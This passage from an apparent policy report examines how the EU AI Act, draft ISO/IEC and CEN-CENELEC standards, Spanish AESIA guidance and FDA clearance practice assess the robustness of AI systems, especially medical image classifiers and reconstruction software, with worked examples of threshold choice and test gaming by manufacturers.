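For most of the listed uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, with no outside check before the system goes on sale. Of the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can need a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

AI in regulated products goes through the assessment that the product law already requires, with the AI requirements added. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act, clarifies that a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications set by the Commission, that cover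 all the AI requirements. There is no harmonised standard on robustness yet, so this option would not be available today.

Notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in them if they meet conditions on independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Each body must specify in its application which kinds of AI it wants to assess, using separate codes for systems that process images and video, text, and sound. This matters for unstable models because a body that knows X-ray machines well may never have run a worst-case search.

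After the sale, national market surveillance authorities supervise the system. EdLaw's summary of the Act, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, notes that people affected by a system can complain to these authorities. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, with several exceptions, including AI in regulated products. A national authority would therefore supervise the X-ray software even if it ran on the provider's own general-purpose model. For systems under its supervision, the AI Office can inspect premises, order access to the system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover until the company cooperates.

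EdLaw's summary gives a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of most duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for supplying misleading information. Large companies face whichever figure is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million for breaching Article 15. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, and the 2026 amendment extends this to "small mid-caps", the next size up. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would face at most €3 million for the same breach.

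### General-purpose models with systemic risk

A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can perform many tasks and may be built into many products. The Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning their capabilities could have a significant impact across the EU's market or society. Nolte and colleagues note that the Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

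Article 55, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website, lists the duties, which have applied since August 2025. Providers must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". Nolte and colleagues consider whether "adequate" sets a lower standard than "appropriate" in Article 15, but several official translations, including the French and German, use the same word for both.

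Article 55 has no equivalent of Article 15(4), so it does not explicitly require models to withstand noise, distribution shift or other accidental causes of error. A language model whose medical advice changes when a patient types extra spaces does not necessarily breach Article 55. The adversarial testing it requires is meant to find systemic risks, and a wrong answer to one patient is not normally one.

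If a company builds a high-risk medical product on that model, Article 15 applies to the product, and its provider has to deal with the extra spaces. The provider may need information that only the model's developer has. The amended Act therefore requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs in order to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the model is open-source.

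### The position after the 2026 amendment

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The European Union attributes the postponement to late technical standards and guidance, and to delays in setting up national authorities.

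Older products may be exempt for much longer. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a system before the start date, it can keep selling identical units, and the Act's high-risk rules apply only once the design changes significantly. X-ray software that first went on sale in July 2028 could still be on sale in 2035 without meeting Article 15, although medical device law would still apply. Retraining a classifier to make it more stable might count as a significant change, so providers have some reason not to fix a known weakness. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

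The amendment also takes machinery out of the group of products to which Article 15 applies directly. The Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The manufacturer of a factory robot with an unstable camera system should then have similar duties under that regulation, but nobody can compare the two sets of duties until the Commission has written the new requirements. In the meantime, if a manufacturer follows harmonised standards under the AI Act, its AI will be presumed to meet the machinery rules too.

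Medical devices stay under the AI Act, but their duties could become narrower too. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where a product law already gives equal or better protection, and it may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 in those cases. The effect on an unstable classifier will depend mainly on whether the product law contains anything as specific as Article 15's reference to adversarial examples.

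The European Commission has not yet issued guidance on how robust a high-risk system must be. It published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026). The draft helps companies work out whether a system is high-risk, but not how stable it has to be. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that more guidelines will follow to help companies comply. The amended Act requires guidelines on how the AI rules fit together with product laws by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring after the sale by 2 September 2027. It also requires guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, but sets no date for them.

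## How technical standards turn robustness into a test

Until the Commission issues its guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, a company that needs a robustness test has to look for one in technical standards. The most detailed standards are in the ISO/IEC 24029 series, which covers only neural networks.

Part 1, from 2021, is an overview. It divides assessment methods into three types, as *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) describes. Statistical methods measure how far performance drops on altered data, formal methods prove a property mathematically, and empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. European standards bodies have adopted part 1, but it is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

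Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which verifiers use to produce proofs. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, points out that some of these methods require the model's weights, while others only require running it. Proofs often fail for large image models, so a provider will usually need statistical methods as well.

Part 3 deals with those. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft for comment in December 2025, with a warning that the text could still change.

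### What the draft of part 3 measures

The draft defines robustness as the ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". No product can do that, so the provider first has to describe the domain, meaning the inputs the model is meant to handle. Some tests then cover rare or difficult conditions inside the domain, including adversarial examples. Others use inputs from outside it. For instance, a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany might be tested on Austrian German, so that users know what would happen if they relied on it in Austria.

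The draft defines stability as "invariant output under specified perturbations". Sensitivity applies where the output may move a little but has to stay within a set range, or where the model's confidence may vary. A label such as "urgent" calls for a stability test. For an insulin pump, AESIA's example, sensitivity is the better property, because the dose can change with the readings but must stay within the recommended limits. (Doctors use "sensitivity" for the share of sick patients that a test finds, so a report on a medical device should make clear which meaning applies.)

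Because the test covers only what is "specified", a model that is stable under the noise on the provider's list may pass and still be unstable under a perturbation that nobody listed.

The draft offers three main ways to reach a verdict, each with a threshold that the provider must fix before the assessment.

| Method | What the tester measures | The model passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | The difference between the model's score on normal data and on altered or unusual data | The drop is below the threshold |
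| Targeted test | The share of test cases that fail under a known perturbation | The failure rate is below the threshold |
| Probability of violation | The estimated chance that a perturbation breaks the required property | The estimate is below a critical probability |

Measures of accuracy and stability can disagree. If noise turns 40 right answers into wrong ones and 40 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy stays the same, but a targeted test of stability would count 80 changed labels. The stability test only compares the model's outputs before and after the change, so it needs no answer key but cannot show which output was right.

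Estimating the probability of a rare failure by plain sampling takes many runs. To support a rate of one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million runs without a failure. The draft mentions a shortcut called multi-level splitting. Suppose that the score for "urgent" is 5 points ahead of the score for "routine". The tester makes 1,000 noisy copies of the scan and finds the lead that only a tenth of them fall below, say 4.2 points. Starting from those copies, the tester generates another 1,000 with a lead below 4.2, finds the next such level, and repeats. If the lead reaches zero after six rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and the tester has used far fewer than 3 million runs. The draft notes that such methods are not sound, so a low estimate does not prove that the failure rate is low.

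Some of the other suggestions are weaker. The draft treats low Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads probability across labels, as a sign of robustness. But an unstable model can also have low entropy. It can give a scan a 99% probability of being urgent and a nearly identical copy a 99% probability of being routine. With two labels, each prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. The draft advises using two further measures, an estimate of the smallest harmful perturbation and the curvature of the model's output, only to compare models.

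Under the standard's two-sentence clause on measuring adversarial robustness, the tester sets a maximum perturbation and counts the misclassified inputs, using a search such as the fast gradient sign method or projected gradient descent. The clause does not specify the perturbation size or require a strong search, so a provider could use only the single-step fast gradient sign method and report a robustness score that a stronger search would sharply reduce.

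### One assessment, two verdicts

The software that sorts chest X-rays into "urgent" and "routine" can serve as an example, again with invented figures.

| Step | Choice or result |
|---|---|
| Operating domain | Frontal chest X-rays of standing adults, taken with two named detectors |
| Perturbation | Random noise at up to twice the detector's normal level |
| Expected behaviour | Stability: the label stays the same |
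| Threshold, fixed beforehand | The label changes on fewer than 2% of scans |
| Test data | 2,000 scans of different patients, none used in training, each with one noisy copy |
| Result | The label changes on 36 scans, or 1.8% |
| Decision | The software passes |

The draft requires the provider to justify the 2% based on the task, the domain, the particular use, existing knowledge and good practice. For example, if radiologists who read the same scans twice changed their verdict on 2% of them, the provider could argue that software below this level is at least as consistent as the radiologists it assists.

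Another provider might base the threshold on the hospital's workload. If the hospital takes 500 scans a day, a rate of 1.8% means nine unreliable labels a day, and the staff may have time to catch only five. The provider would then set the threshold at 1%, and the same software would fail. Both thresholds can be justified under the draft's criteria, and the draft has no rule for choosing between them. An assessor can check that the provider set and justified a threshold, and can dispute a poor justification, but the draft doesn't give a correct threshold to compare it with.

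The choice of measure has the same effect. Of the 2,000 scans, 200 are really urgent.

| | Correct without added noise | Correct with added noise | Drop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 2,000 scans | 95.0% | 94.2% | 0.8 points |
| The 200 urgent scans | 95.0% | 89.0% | 6.0 points |

A provider that allowed accuracy to drop by up to 1 point would pass, while one that allowed the share of urgent scans found to drop by up to 5 points would fail on the same labels. The draft is more helpful to the assessor here because it requires measures appropriate to the task, and for emergency patients the measure in the second row is clearly the one that matters.

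Chance also affects the verdict. With 36 changes in 2,000 scans, the true rate could be from about 1.3% to 2.5%, so the result doesn't establish that it is below 2%. The draft compares the measured rate directly with the threshold and sets no minimum number of test cases, so a provider with a poor model is more likely to pass with a small test. A model that fails on 3% of scans has about a 19% chance of passing a 2% threshold on 100 scans, but less than a 1% chance on 2,000. A stricter rule would require 95% confidence that the true rate is below the threshold. With 2,000 scans, that would allow at most 29 changed labels, and the X-ray software would fail.

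If a provider sets no threshold at the start of a project, the draft lets it set one during development in light of a baseline evaluation. A provider could therefore run the noise test privately, get a result of 1.8%, and then adopt 2% as its threshold for the official assessment. To check for this, an assessor should ask for dated records of the threshold and of every earlier test.

The draft requires the provider to test each perturbation separately, where possible, and in meaningful combinations, such as noise in a scan of a patient standing slightly askew. If the provider moves the model to a chip with less precise arithmetic, it should check that the thresholds still hold. Once the software is in use, the provider has to collect new representative scans regularly and apply the same thresholds to them, more often where the risk is higher.

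### The European standard on robustness

The provider of the X-ray software would gain a presumption of conformity with Article 15 only by following a harmonised standard. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards for high-risk AI, and it amended the request in 2025. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the original deadline was 30 April 2025. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements and with how the standards fitted together.

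The delay led to a dispute over procedure. Bertuzzi reported in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts* (October 2025) that the two bodies had suspended their usual search for consensus and given the delayed items to a chosen group. Many of the specialists already doing the work objected strongly, and critics thought the decision broke the bodies' own rules. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2025) describes two decisions from that autumn as attempts to support the committee that drafts the AI standards.

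Four European standards or projects matter most for an unstable model. The "pr" in a number marks a draft.

| Number | Subject | Latest listed status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | Adopted on 12 July 2026, in the Official Journal since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Out for comment since 7 May 2026, publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Draft, with a German edition dated January 2027 |
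| EN 18229-5 (planned) | Robustness | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |

The main document for Article 15(4) is prEN 18229-2, a draft that covers accuracy and robustness together. According to the *AI trustworthiness framework* page of the German standards body DIN, the project started on 9 September 2025, more than four months after the original deadline for the finished standards. A second project began in August 2026 for a part 5 on robustness alone, but DIN lists no draft of it yet. If the detailed robustness tests move to part 5, they may arrive well after the rules on accuracy.

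Even prEN 18229-2 has little time left. The cybersecurity draft's schedule allows about eight months from the start of the comment period to publication, and EN 18286 took another three months to reach the Official Journal. At that pace, if comments on prEN 18229-2 begin in January 2027, it would become a harmonised standard around December 2027, when the rules for the listed high-risk uses start. This may be optimistic, because the cybersecurity draft entered its comment period more than eight months late.

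EN 18286 is the first standard to gain harmonised status under the Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it sets requirements for AI providers' quality management systems, which cover matters such as who approves a design and how the company keeps its test records. The standard supports Article 17, on quality management, so following it gives a provider no presumption of conformity with the Act's robustness requirements. A company can keep excellent records and still have a classifier whose output changes when noise too faint to see is added to an image.

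The cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, will deal more directly with the model itself. It supports Article 15(5) and has separate clauses on adversarial testing, on what the tester assumes the attacker knows, and on acceptance criteria. Its scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a security measure is adequate. It also states that no measures can guarantee protection against every attack. A provider may replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with a different one if the technical documentation justifies the change, so the provider's own reasoning will again decide part of the outcome.

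The Commission could not simply list the ISO/IEC series instead. It examined ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on AI management, and rejected it for Article 17 because its idea of risk and overall aim differ from the Act's. The Commission will check the final European standards for wording clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and for reproducible tests that can demonstrate compliance objectively. The draft of part 3 would have difficulty meeting the first requirement because two providers with identical software could justify different thresholds and reach opposite results, even though a justified threshold is not arbitrary in the ordinary sense.

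If the standards fail this review, the Commission may reconsider whether to write its own common specifications. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, although it was considering guidance to fill the gap.

### Interim advice from Spain

AESIA's robustness guideline, revised on 10 December 2025, is meant for providers who cannot wait for the European standards. It came out of a Spanish pilot project in which companies tried out the Act's requirements under supervision. The guideline is not binding. AESIA plans to update it as the standards appear and names prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for assessment.

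The guideline sets out six steps. The provider chooses robustness goals and measures, plans experiments, runs them, analyses the results, interprets them and decides whether the system is robust enough. The experiments can be statistical, formal or empirical, and AESIA expects most providers to combine them. It recommends perturbing the test inputs, for example by adding blur or vibration to images or changing their brightness, and running the tests on hardware with the same computing capacity as the final product.

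One worked example is software that helps police detect false crime reports. The provider selects equal numbers of true and false reports, replaces 5% of the words in each at random, and checks how much the output varies. AESIA considers labeling a true report as false the worst error, because the police may then mishandle it. The test is easy to run, but someone has to check that the altered reports still deserve their original labels, as with any change of wording.

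AESIA also asks providers to check local robustness, around particular inputs, and global robustness, over the whole permitted range. Proving global robustness is not feasible for the X-ray software, so the provider would have to explain what it did instead.

The technical documentation should include:

- how to obtain and interpret each robustness measure;
- the permitted ranges of the inputs, outputs and adjustable settings;
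- the lowest acceptable value of each measure;
- known conflicts with other aims, such as privacy;
- new test results after every retraining or other relevant change.

If the system falls below its guaranteed minimum, the provider must have a way to alert a person or shut the system down. This is probably the most useful part of the guideline for a hospital, because it links the documented minimum to an action.

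Other parts are less helpful. The annex on measures mostly lists ordinary accuracy scores, which help assess robustness only if the provider calculates them both before and after a perturbation. The section on certifying robustness suggests ethical software licences, which can restrict what people do with a model but don't affect whether noise changes its output.

### Vague standards and gamed tests

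Tamponi and colleagues argue that a general standard on robustness will always be too vague, because robustness depends on what has to stay stable and under which changes. They compare tests of two medical image classifiers of the same broad type. One team tested a classifier that detects kidney cancer in tissue samples against six kinds of adversarial attack. Another team trained a classifier to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays of patients from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on patients in the United States. Both teams measured how well the model separated sick from healthy patients before and after the change, but the assessments otherwise had little in common.

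Tamponi and colleagues propose a layered system of standards. A general standard would set the terms and principles, and standards for each field would list the relevant perturbations and their causes. The standards bodies would also keep a public collection of recommended tests, and providers could add their own methods and experience.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because it shows only what two research teams chose to study. An intruder could alter a chest X-ray as easily as a tissue image, and hospitals also differ in how they prepare tissue samples. Article 15 would require a provider of either product to consider both accidents and attacks. A field-specific standard that let makers of chest X-ray software skip adversarial tests would be hard to reconcile with the Act.

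The Commission's Joint Research Centre prefers a small number of general standards, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary. Separate standards for each field would need more experts and more time, and the general ones are already well over a year late. Tamponi and colleagues reply that the Commission's own request allows for specifications by field and calls for at least a range of technical options, with guidance on how to apply them.

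The X-ray example suggests that a general standard could require a minimum test size, a margin for chance and a measure that counts the most dangerous error without drawing on any knowledge of radiology. Choosing between 1% and 2% does require that knowledge, so a standard for medical imaging would help most with that choice.

A precise test may lead providers to improve the score instead of the product. If the standard named one kind of random noise at one strength, a provider could train the X-ray software on exactly that noise. The failure rate might fall from 1.8% to 0.3% while the software remained just as unreliable on scans blurred by a patient's breathing. AESIA's procedure allows a subtler version of this problem, because a provider that misses its goal may change the measures, the experiments or the analysis as well as the model, and it repeats the cycle until it reaches the goal.

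Making the test vaguer would not prevent gaming, since a provider who writes the whole test can game it more easily than one who follows a fixed test. Training on realistic noise is also good if it improves the product. The repeated tests in the draft of part 3 are a partial safeguard because they use fresh data from actual use, which a provider cannot train on in advance. An assessor could add another safeguard by withholding some test conditions, for example by announcing the kinds of perturbation but not the exact patterns.

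### Who writes the thresholds

A failure rate of 2% is partly a technical figure and partly a judgement about how many patients may wait because of a wrong label, so it matters who sits on the committees. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards and that outsiders could not see whom the experts represented. It called for the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the minutes and working documents to be published.

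The Commission replied that companies bring necessary expertise and are the main users of the standards. It cited a survey by one of the drafting committee's groups, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the members. But it acknowledged that it holds no official statistics and that the membership list does not show professional affiliations. Outsiders therefore cannot check the survey against the list. A headcount also would not show who has most influence over a particular clause, since some participants can afford to attend far more meetings than others.

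The Commission argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal lists the finished standard, and that releasing working papers would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. Anyone can comment during the public enquiry, but by then the committee has usually settled the structure of a test, and an outsider seeing a threshold for the first time cannot tell which alternatives the committee rejected or why. Access improves at the end of the process, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires disclosure of harmonised standards that form part of EU law.

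The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a decision summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026). The Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more open procedures and suggested several ways to do so. prEN 18229-2 is still in draft and work on part 5 has barely begun, so the standards bodies could still publish the reasons for any robustness thresholds along with the thresholds themselves.

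## How medical device regulators review learned models

Medical device regulators have been approving learned models for years without a standard for robustness. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices onto the market, most of them for radiology. Delfino and colleagues all work at the FDA but write in a personal capacity.

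### Clearance by comparison

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most imaging devices fall into the middle one, class II, and reach the market through the 510(k) procedure. The manufacturer names a predicate, a device already legally on sale, and shows that the new device is as safe and effective for the same purpose. If the FDA agrees, it declares the two "substantially equivalent". The two devices can use different technology. Under the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a device with AI can be equivalent to one without it if the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

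How much evidence a manufacturer needs depends on what it claims. Many scanners have a general claim, such as producing images of the whole body. Delfino and colleagues explain that manufacturers support such claims with laboratory measurements, sample images and overall ratings of image quality. Manufacturers generally don't have to show, for example, how well a doctor can find liver tumours in the images, because studying every possible use would be too burdensome. A manufacturer that claims its scanner is suited to a specific task has to supply data on that task.

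A cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next one, so the comparisons can form a chain. One such chain starts with ASiR-V, a CT reconstruction method from the scanner manufacturer GE that uses a statistical model rather than a neural network. The details of the first two learned products come from GE's summaries for the FDA, as reproduced on the Innolitics website.

| Product | Cleared | Predicate | Reader study | Disturbances tested |
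|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Learning Image Reconstruction | April 2019 | ASiR-V | 60 cases, 9 radiologists | Metal, patient movement, body parts outside the field of view |
| The same, with a redesigned network | February 2022 | The 2019 version | 40 cases, 6 radiologists | The same three |
| True Definition DL | March 2026 | The 2022 version | No numbers given | "Robustness" and hallucinations, no figures given |

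In the 2019 summary, Innolitics' *Deep Learning Image Reconstruction*, GE stated that the learned method introduced no new risks. Thirteen months later, Antun and colleagues published evidence of instability in learned reconstruction. They tested research networks, so their results do not show that GE's product is unstable. But the results do raise the question of whether a faint disturbance can make a learned method produce a false but realistic detail, a question that hardly arises for a statistical method.

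For the 2022 version, GE changed the network's design and retrained it. The tests in Innolitics' copy of that summary compare the new images with those from ASiR-V, not the 2019 network. A fixed reference keeps small losses from adding up over successive versions. However, the public has no direct comparison of the old and new networks, which a hospital would want before installing the update.

### One fast MRI product

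GE's Sonic DL reconstructs MRI images from scans that record as little as a twelfth of the usual data. The first version, described in Innolitics' *Sonic DL*, handled only moving images of the heart. In June 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared a version that added a second network for three-dimensional scans of any part of the body. Since the predicate (the previously cleared device used for comparison) had no such network, GE compared the new network mainly with conventional fast-scan methods.

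| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Image-error scores | Digital and physical test objects | Above the set minimum at every speed |
| Detection of faint objects by a computer | Simulated detection task | At 8-fold speed, about as good as a conventional method at 4-fold |
| Inserted details | Real scans of several body parts | "Low risk of hallucination", no figures given |
| Brain volumes | 15 complete scans | Differences mostly below 5% |
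| First reader study | 120 image series from 54 people at 7 sites | Images of diagnostic quality |
| Second reader study | 120 images made from 30 complete scans, all from GE | Diagnostic quality, with lower scores at higher speeds |

One of the image-error scores, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, had to reach 30 decibels, which allows an average squared error of 0.001 times the square of the brightest possible value. If a lesion covers 0.1% of the image and differs from the surrounding tissue by 30% of the brightest possible value, erasing it adds 0.001 × 0.3² = 0.00009, only 9% of that allowance. A network could delete the lesion and still meet this requirement. The detection test is more informative because it measures whether faint objects remain visible, and GE acknowledges that they become harder to detect as the scan gets faster.

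The measured brain volumes also changed with speed. At 12-fold acceleration, cortical grey matter volume differed from that in the complete scan by 9.1 ml on average, compared with 3.0 ml for the conventional method. GE considers these differences small. But a hospital that switched methods between two scans of the same patient might mistake part of the difference for a real change in the brain.

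Each reader study involved three radiologists. In the first, the radiologists also commented on any disease they saw. GE reports that these comments agreed with those on the conventional images, but gives no count of disagreements. Even if Sonic DL had produced no false lesions in any of the 54 people, the true rate could still be about 5%, because the sample was small. The people in this study were aged 11 to 80 and had scans of the brain, spine or limbs, whereas the clearance covers patients of all ages and every part of the body. GE also supplied sample images of other parts, including the breast and liver.

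GE describes the test with inserted details as evidence of "stability". It inserted data the network had never seen into real scans, and varied the position and brightness of the insertions and the scan speed. This resembles the 2020 test with playing-card symbols and is a good way to check whether a network preserves unfamiliar details, but it does not test stability under small perturbations. GE also varied the noise level in scans of test objects, but the public summary reports no search for the most damaging noise. The confidential application may contain more.

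GE recommends speeds below the maximum, such as 6-fold to 8-fold for brain scans on a 3-tesla machine. It warns that small, faint lesions may be harder to see at very high speeds and leaves that trade-off to the clinician.

### Images that look better but show less

Radiologists can rate image quality higher on images in which they find fewer tumours. Delfino and colleagues describe a study by Jensen and colleagues in which three radiologists looked for tumours that had spread to the liver. They found 159 of 161 tumours (98.8%) on standard-dose CT images from a conventional method, but only 136 (84.5%) on low-dose images from a learned method. Yet they gave the low-dose images a slightly higher quality score, 3.6 out of 5 against 3.4, and the signal-to-noise ratio was also better. A reader study that measured only image quality would have favoured the low-dose images, even though the radiologists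 missed 25 tumours on them and only two on the standard-dose images.

The study changed the dose and the reconstruction method together, so it can't separate their effects. Delfino and colleagues also give an MRI example that does separate the effects of acceleration and reconstruction method. They added an artificial lesion to a brain scan and reconstructed it separately with a conventional method and a network. The lesion was visible in both images at 4-fold acceleration and missing from both at 8-fold. The conventional 8-fold image was so poor that a radiologist would have distrusted it, but the network's 8-fold image looked good enough for a diagnosis. The network's image also had a lower average error than the conventional 4-fold image, which showed the lesion.

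These failures have different causes, and only some of them would show up in a stability test.

| Failure | Likely type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Liver tumours missed on low-dose CT | Lost information, perhaps made worse by the network | Dose and method changed together |
| Brain lesion missing at 8-fold acceleration | Lost information | The conventional image lost it too |
| False cartilage damage in one man's hip scan, also cited by Delfino and colleagues | Hallucination, cause unclear | A single case cannot separate missing data, unfamiliar anatomy and noise |
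| Worse results on a new scanner or at a new hospital | Distribution shift | The new images differ from the training images |
| A different result after a faint disturbance | Instability | The input has hardly changed |

None of the three clinical and simulated examples establishes instability, because none shows nearly identical measurements leading to clearly different images. Delfino and colleagues nevertheless call instabilities "intrinsic to the data-driven nature of neural networks" and write that neither a different design nor more training data can eliminate them. The claim holds when the scanner has not recorded the difference between two patients, but it is too strong as a general rule, since networks trained with noise matched or beat a classical method in the worst-case tests by Genzel and colleagues.

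Using a model at a different hospital is a more ordinary risk. The FDA's draft guidance warns that a model can learn features peculiar to a study's data, such as a link between a disease and the kind of patient who attended one site. The model then looks accurate until it is used on patients from elsewhere. A stability test on images from the original hospital would not reveal this problem.

### What the draft guidance recommends

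The FDA issued the draft in January 2025 and has not finalised or replaced it. Its list for fiscal 2026 put the final version among its lower priorities. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the final version is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Even the final version will contain recommendations rather than legal duties.

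On robustness, the draft recommends that manufacturers assess how the model copes with "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use", as far as the risk justifies it. Noise from a worn detector is clearly foreseeable, but it is less clear whether a perturbation that only an algorithm would find counts. The draft's section on validation sets no perturbation size or pass mark. The draft does recommend that manufacturers set their own success criteria before a study, justify the number of patients, keep the test data hidden from the developers, and report any difference between the version they tested and the one they sell. These recommendations would prevent some of the threshold-shopping that the draft ISO standard allows.

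The FDA also suggests studies of repeatability and reproducibility where feasible, using patients, test objects or simulations. Running the same file through a fixed network twice shows little, because the result will usually be identical. Scanning the same test object twice is more useful because the noise differs each time, but this still tests random noise rather than the worst case.

The draft recommends reporting results separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, hospital and equipment, among other factors. These subgroup results are the most likely to expose distribution shift, such as when a model works on one brand of scanner but not on another. A subgroup need not be large enough for firm conclusions unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it. For example, if a model is right for 18 of 20 patients scanned on a particular machine, its true accuracy there could be anywhere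 from about 68% to 99%.

The section on cybersecurity covers adversarial examples under the name "model evasion". The FDA suggests adversarial training and strict checks that inputs match expected patterns, and asks manufacturers to explain how they handle any loss of accuracy. At a minimum, they should run fuzz testing, which feeds the software malformed data, and penetration testing, which tries to break into the system. Neither necessarily includes a search for adversarial examples, so a manufacturer could complete both without learning whether an invisible change to an X-ray reverses its software's diagnosis. The altered X-ray would also pass most input checks, because it is a valid file that looks like any other X-ray.

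### Updates and failures after clearance

GE had to submit a new application in December 2021 because it had redesigned its CT network. Manufacturers can now avoid some of these applications with a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to the model, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they carry. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance covers all the main routes to market and explains when a change still needs a new application.

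Such a plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to fix a known weakness without waiting for another review. It also removes an outside check on retraining, which can change the model's stability. If the plan tests each update only for accuracy, it could let an unstable version through. The manufacturer should commit in the plan to repeating its robustness tests for every update, with thresholds fixed in advance and a new search for harmful perturbations each time.

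Manufacturers of cleared devices must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, and recall products that do not conform to requirements. This works well for a cracked part or a program that crashes, but less well for a reconstruction that removes a lesion, because the doctor sees a clean image and has no reason to report anything. The error may become apparent only if the patient has another scan or gets worse, and by then few people would suspect the reconstruction software. A low number of recalls is therefore weak evidence that a product is stable.

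Active monitoring would help, for example by tracking changes in the patients, the scanners and the model's results. The FDA encourages manufacturers to plan for monitoring but generally does not require a plan in a 510(k) application. Monitoring can detect a gradual loss of accuracy after a hospital changes its equipment, but it is unlikely to detect isolated instabilities because a few wrong images a year would hardly change the averages.

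### European and British rules

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, a manufacturer must show that the device itself meets a list of safety and performance requirements, so matching an older device is not enough. For most diagnostic software, a notified body checks the evidence. The manufacturer may use clinical data from an equivalent device, but the two must have similar software algorithms, among other things. A learned network would have difficulty meeting that condition if the older device used a statistical model, as ASiR-V does.

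The regulation requires software to be repeatable and reliable and to perform as intended. Manufacturers must also specify the security measures the software needs, including protection against unauthorised access. But the regulation does not mention adversarial examples, which Article 15(5) of the AI Act explicitly requires to be addressed. After the 2026 amendment to that Act, the Commission may limit its requirements for medical devices where device law protects people equally well or better. The Commission could make a good case for limiting the risk management requirements, since both laws cover risk management in detail. The case would be much weaker for Article 15(5), and exempting devices from it would remove the explicit duty to address adversarial examples.

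In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is working on rules for generative AI, which includes language models. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that FDA and MHRA officials discussed better-suited frameworks at a conference in October 2026. In August, the FDA (2026) had published a discussion paper asking for comments on risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the paper as taking a "competency-based approach". Any such approach will have to deal with language models' sensitivity to wording.

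### Whether regulators should run a stability test

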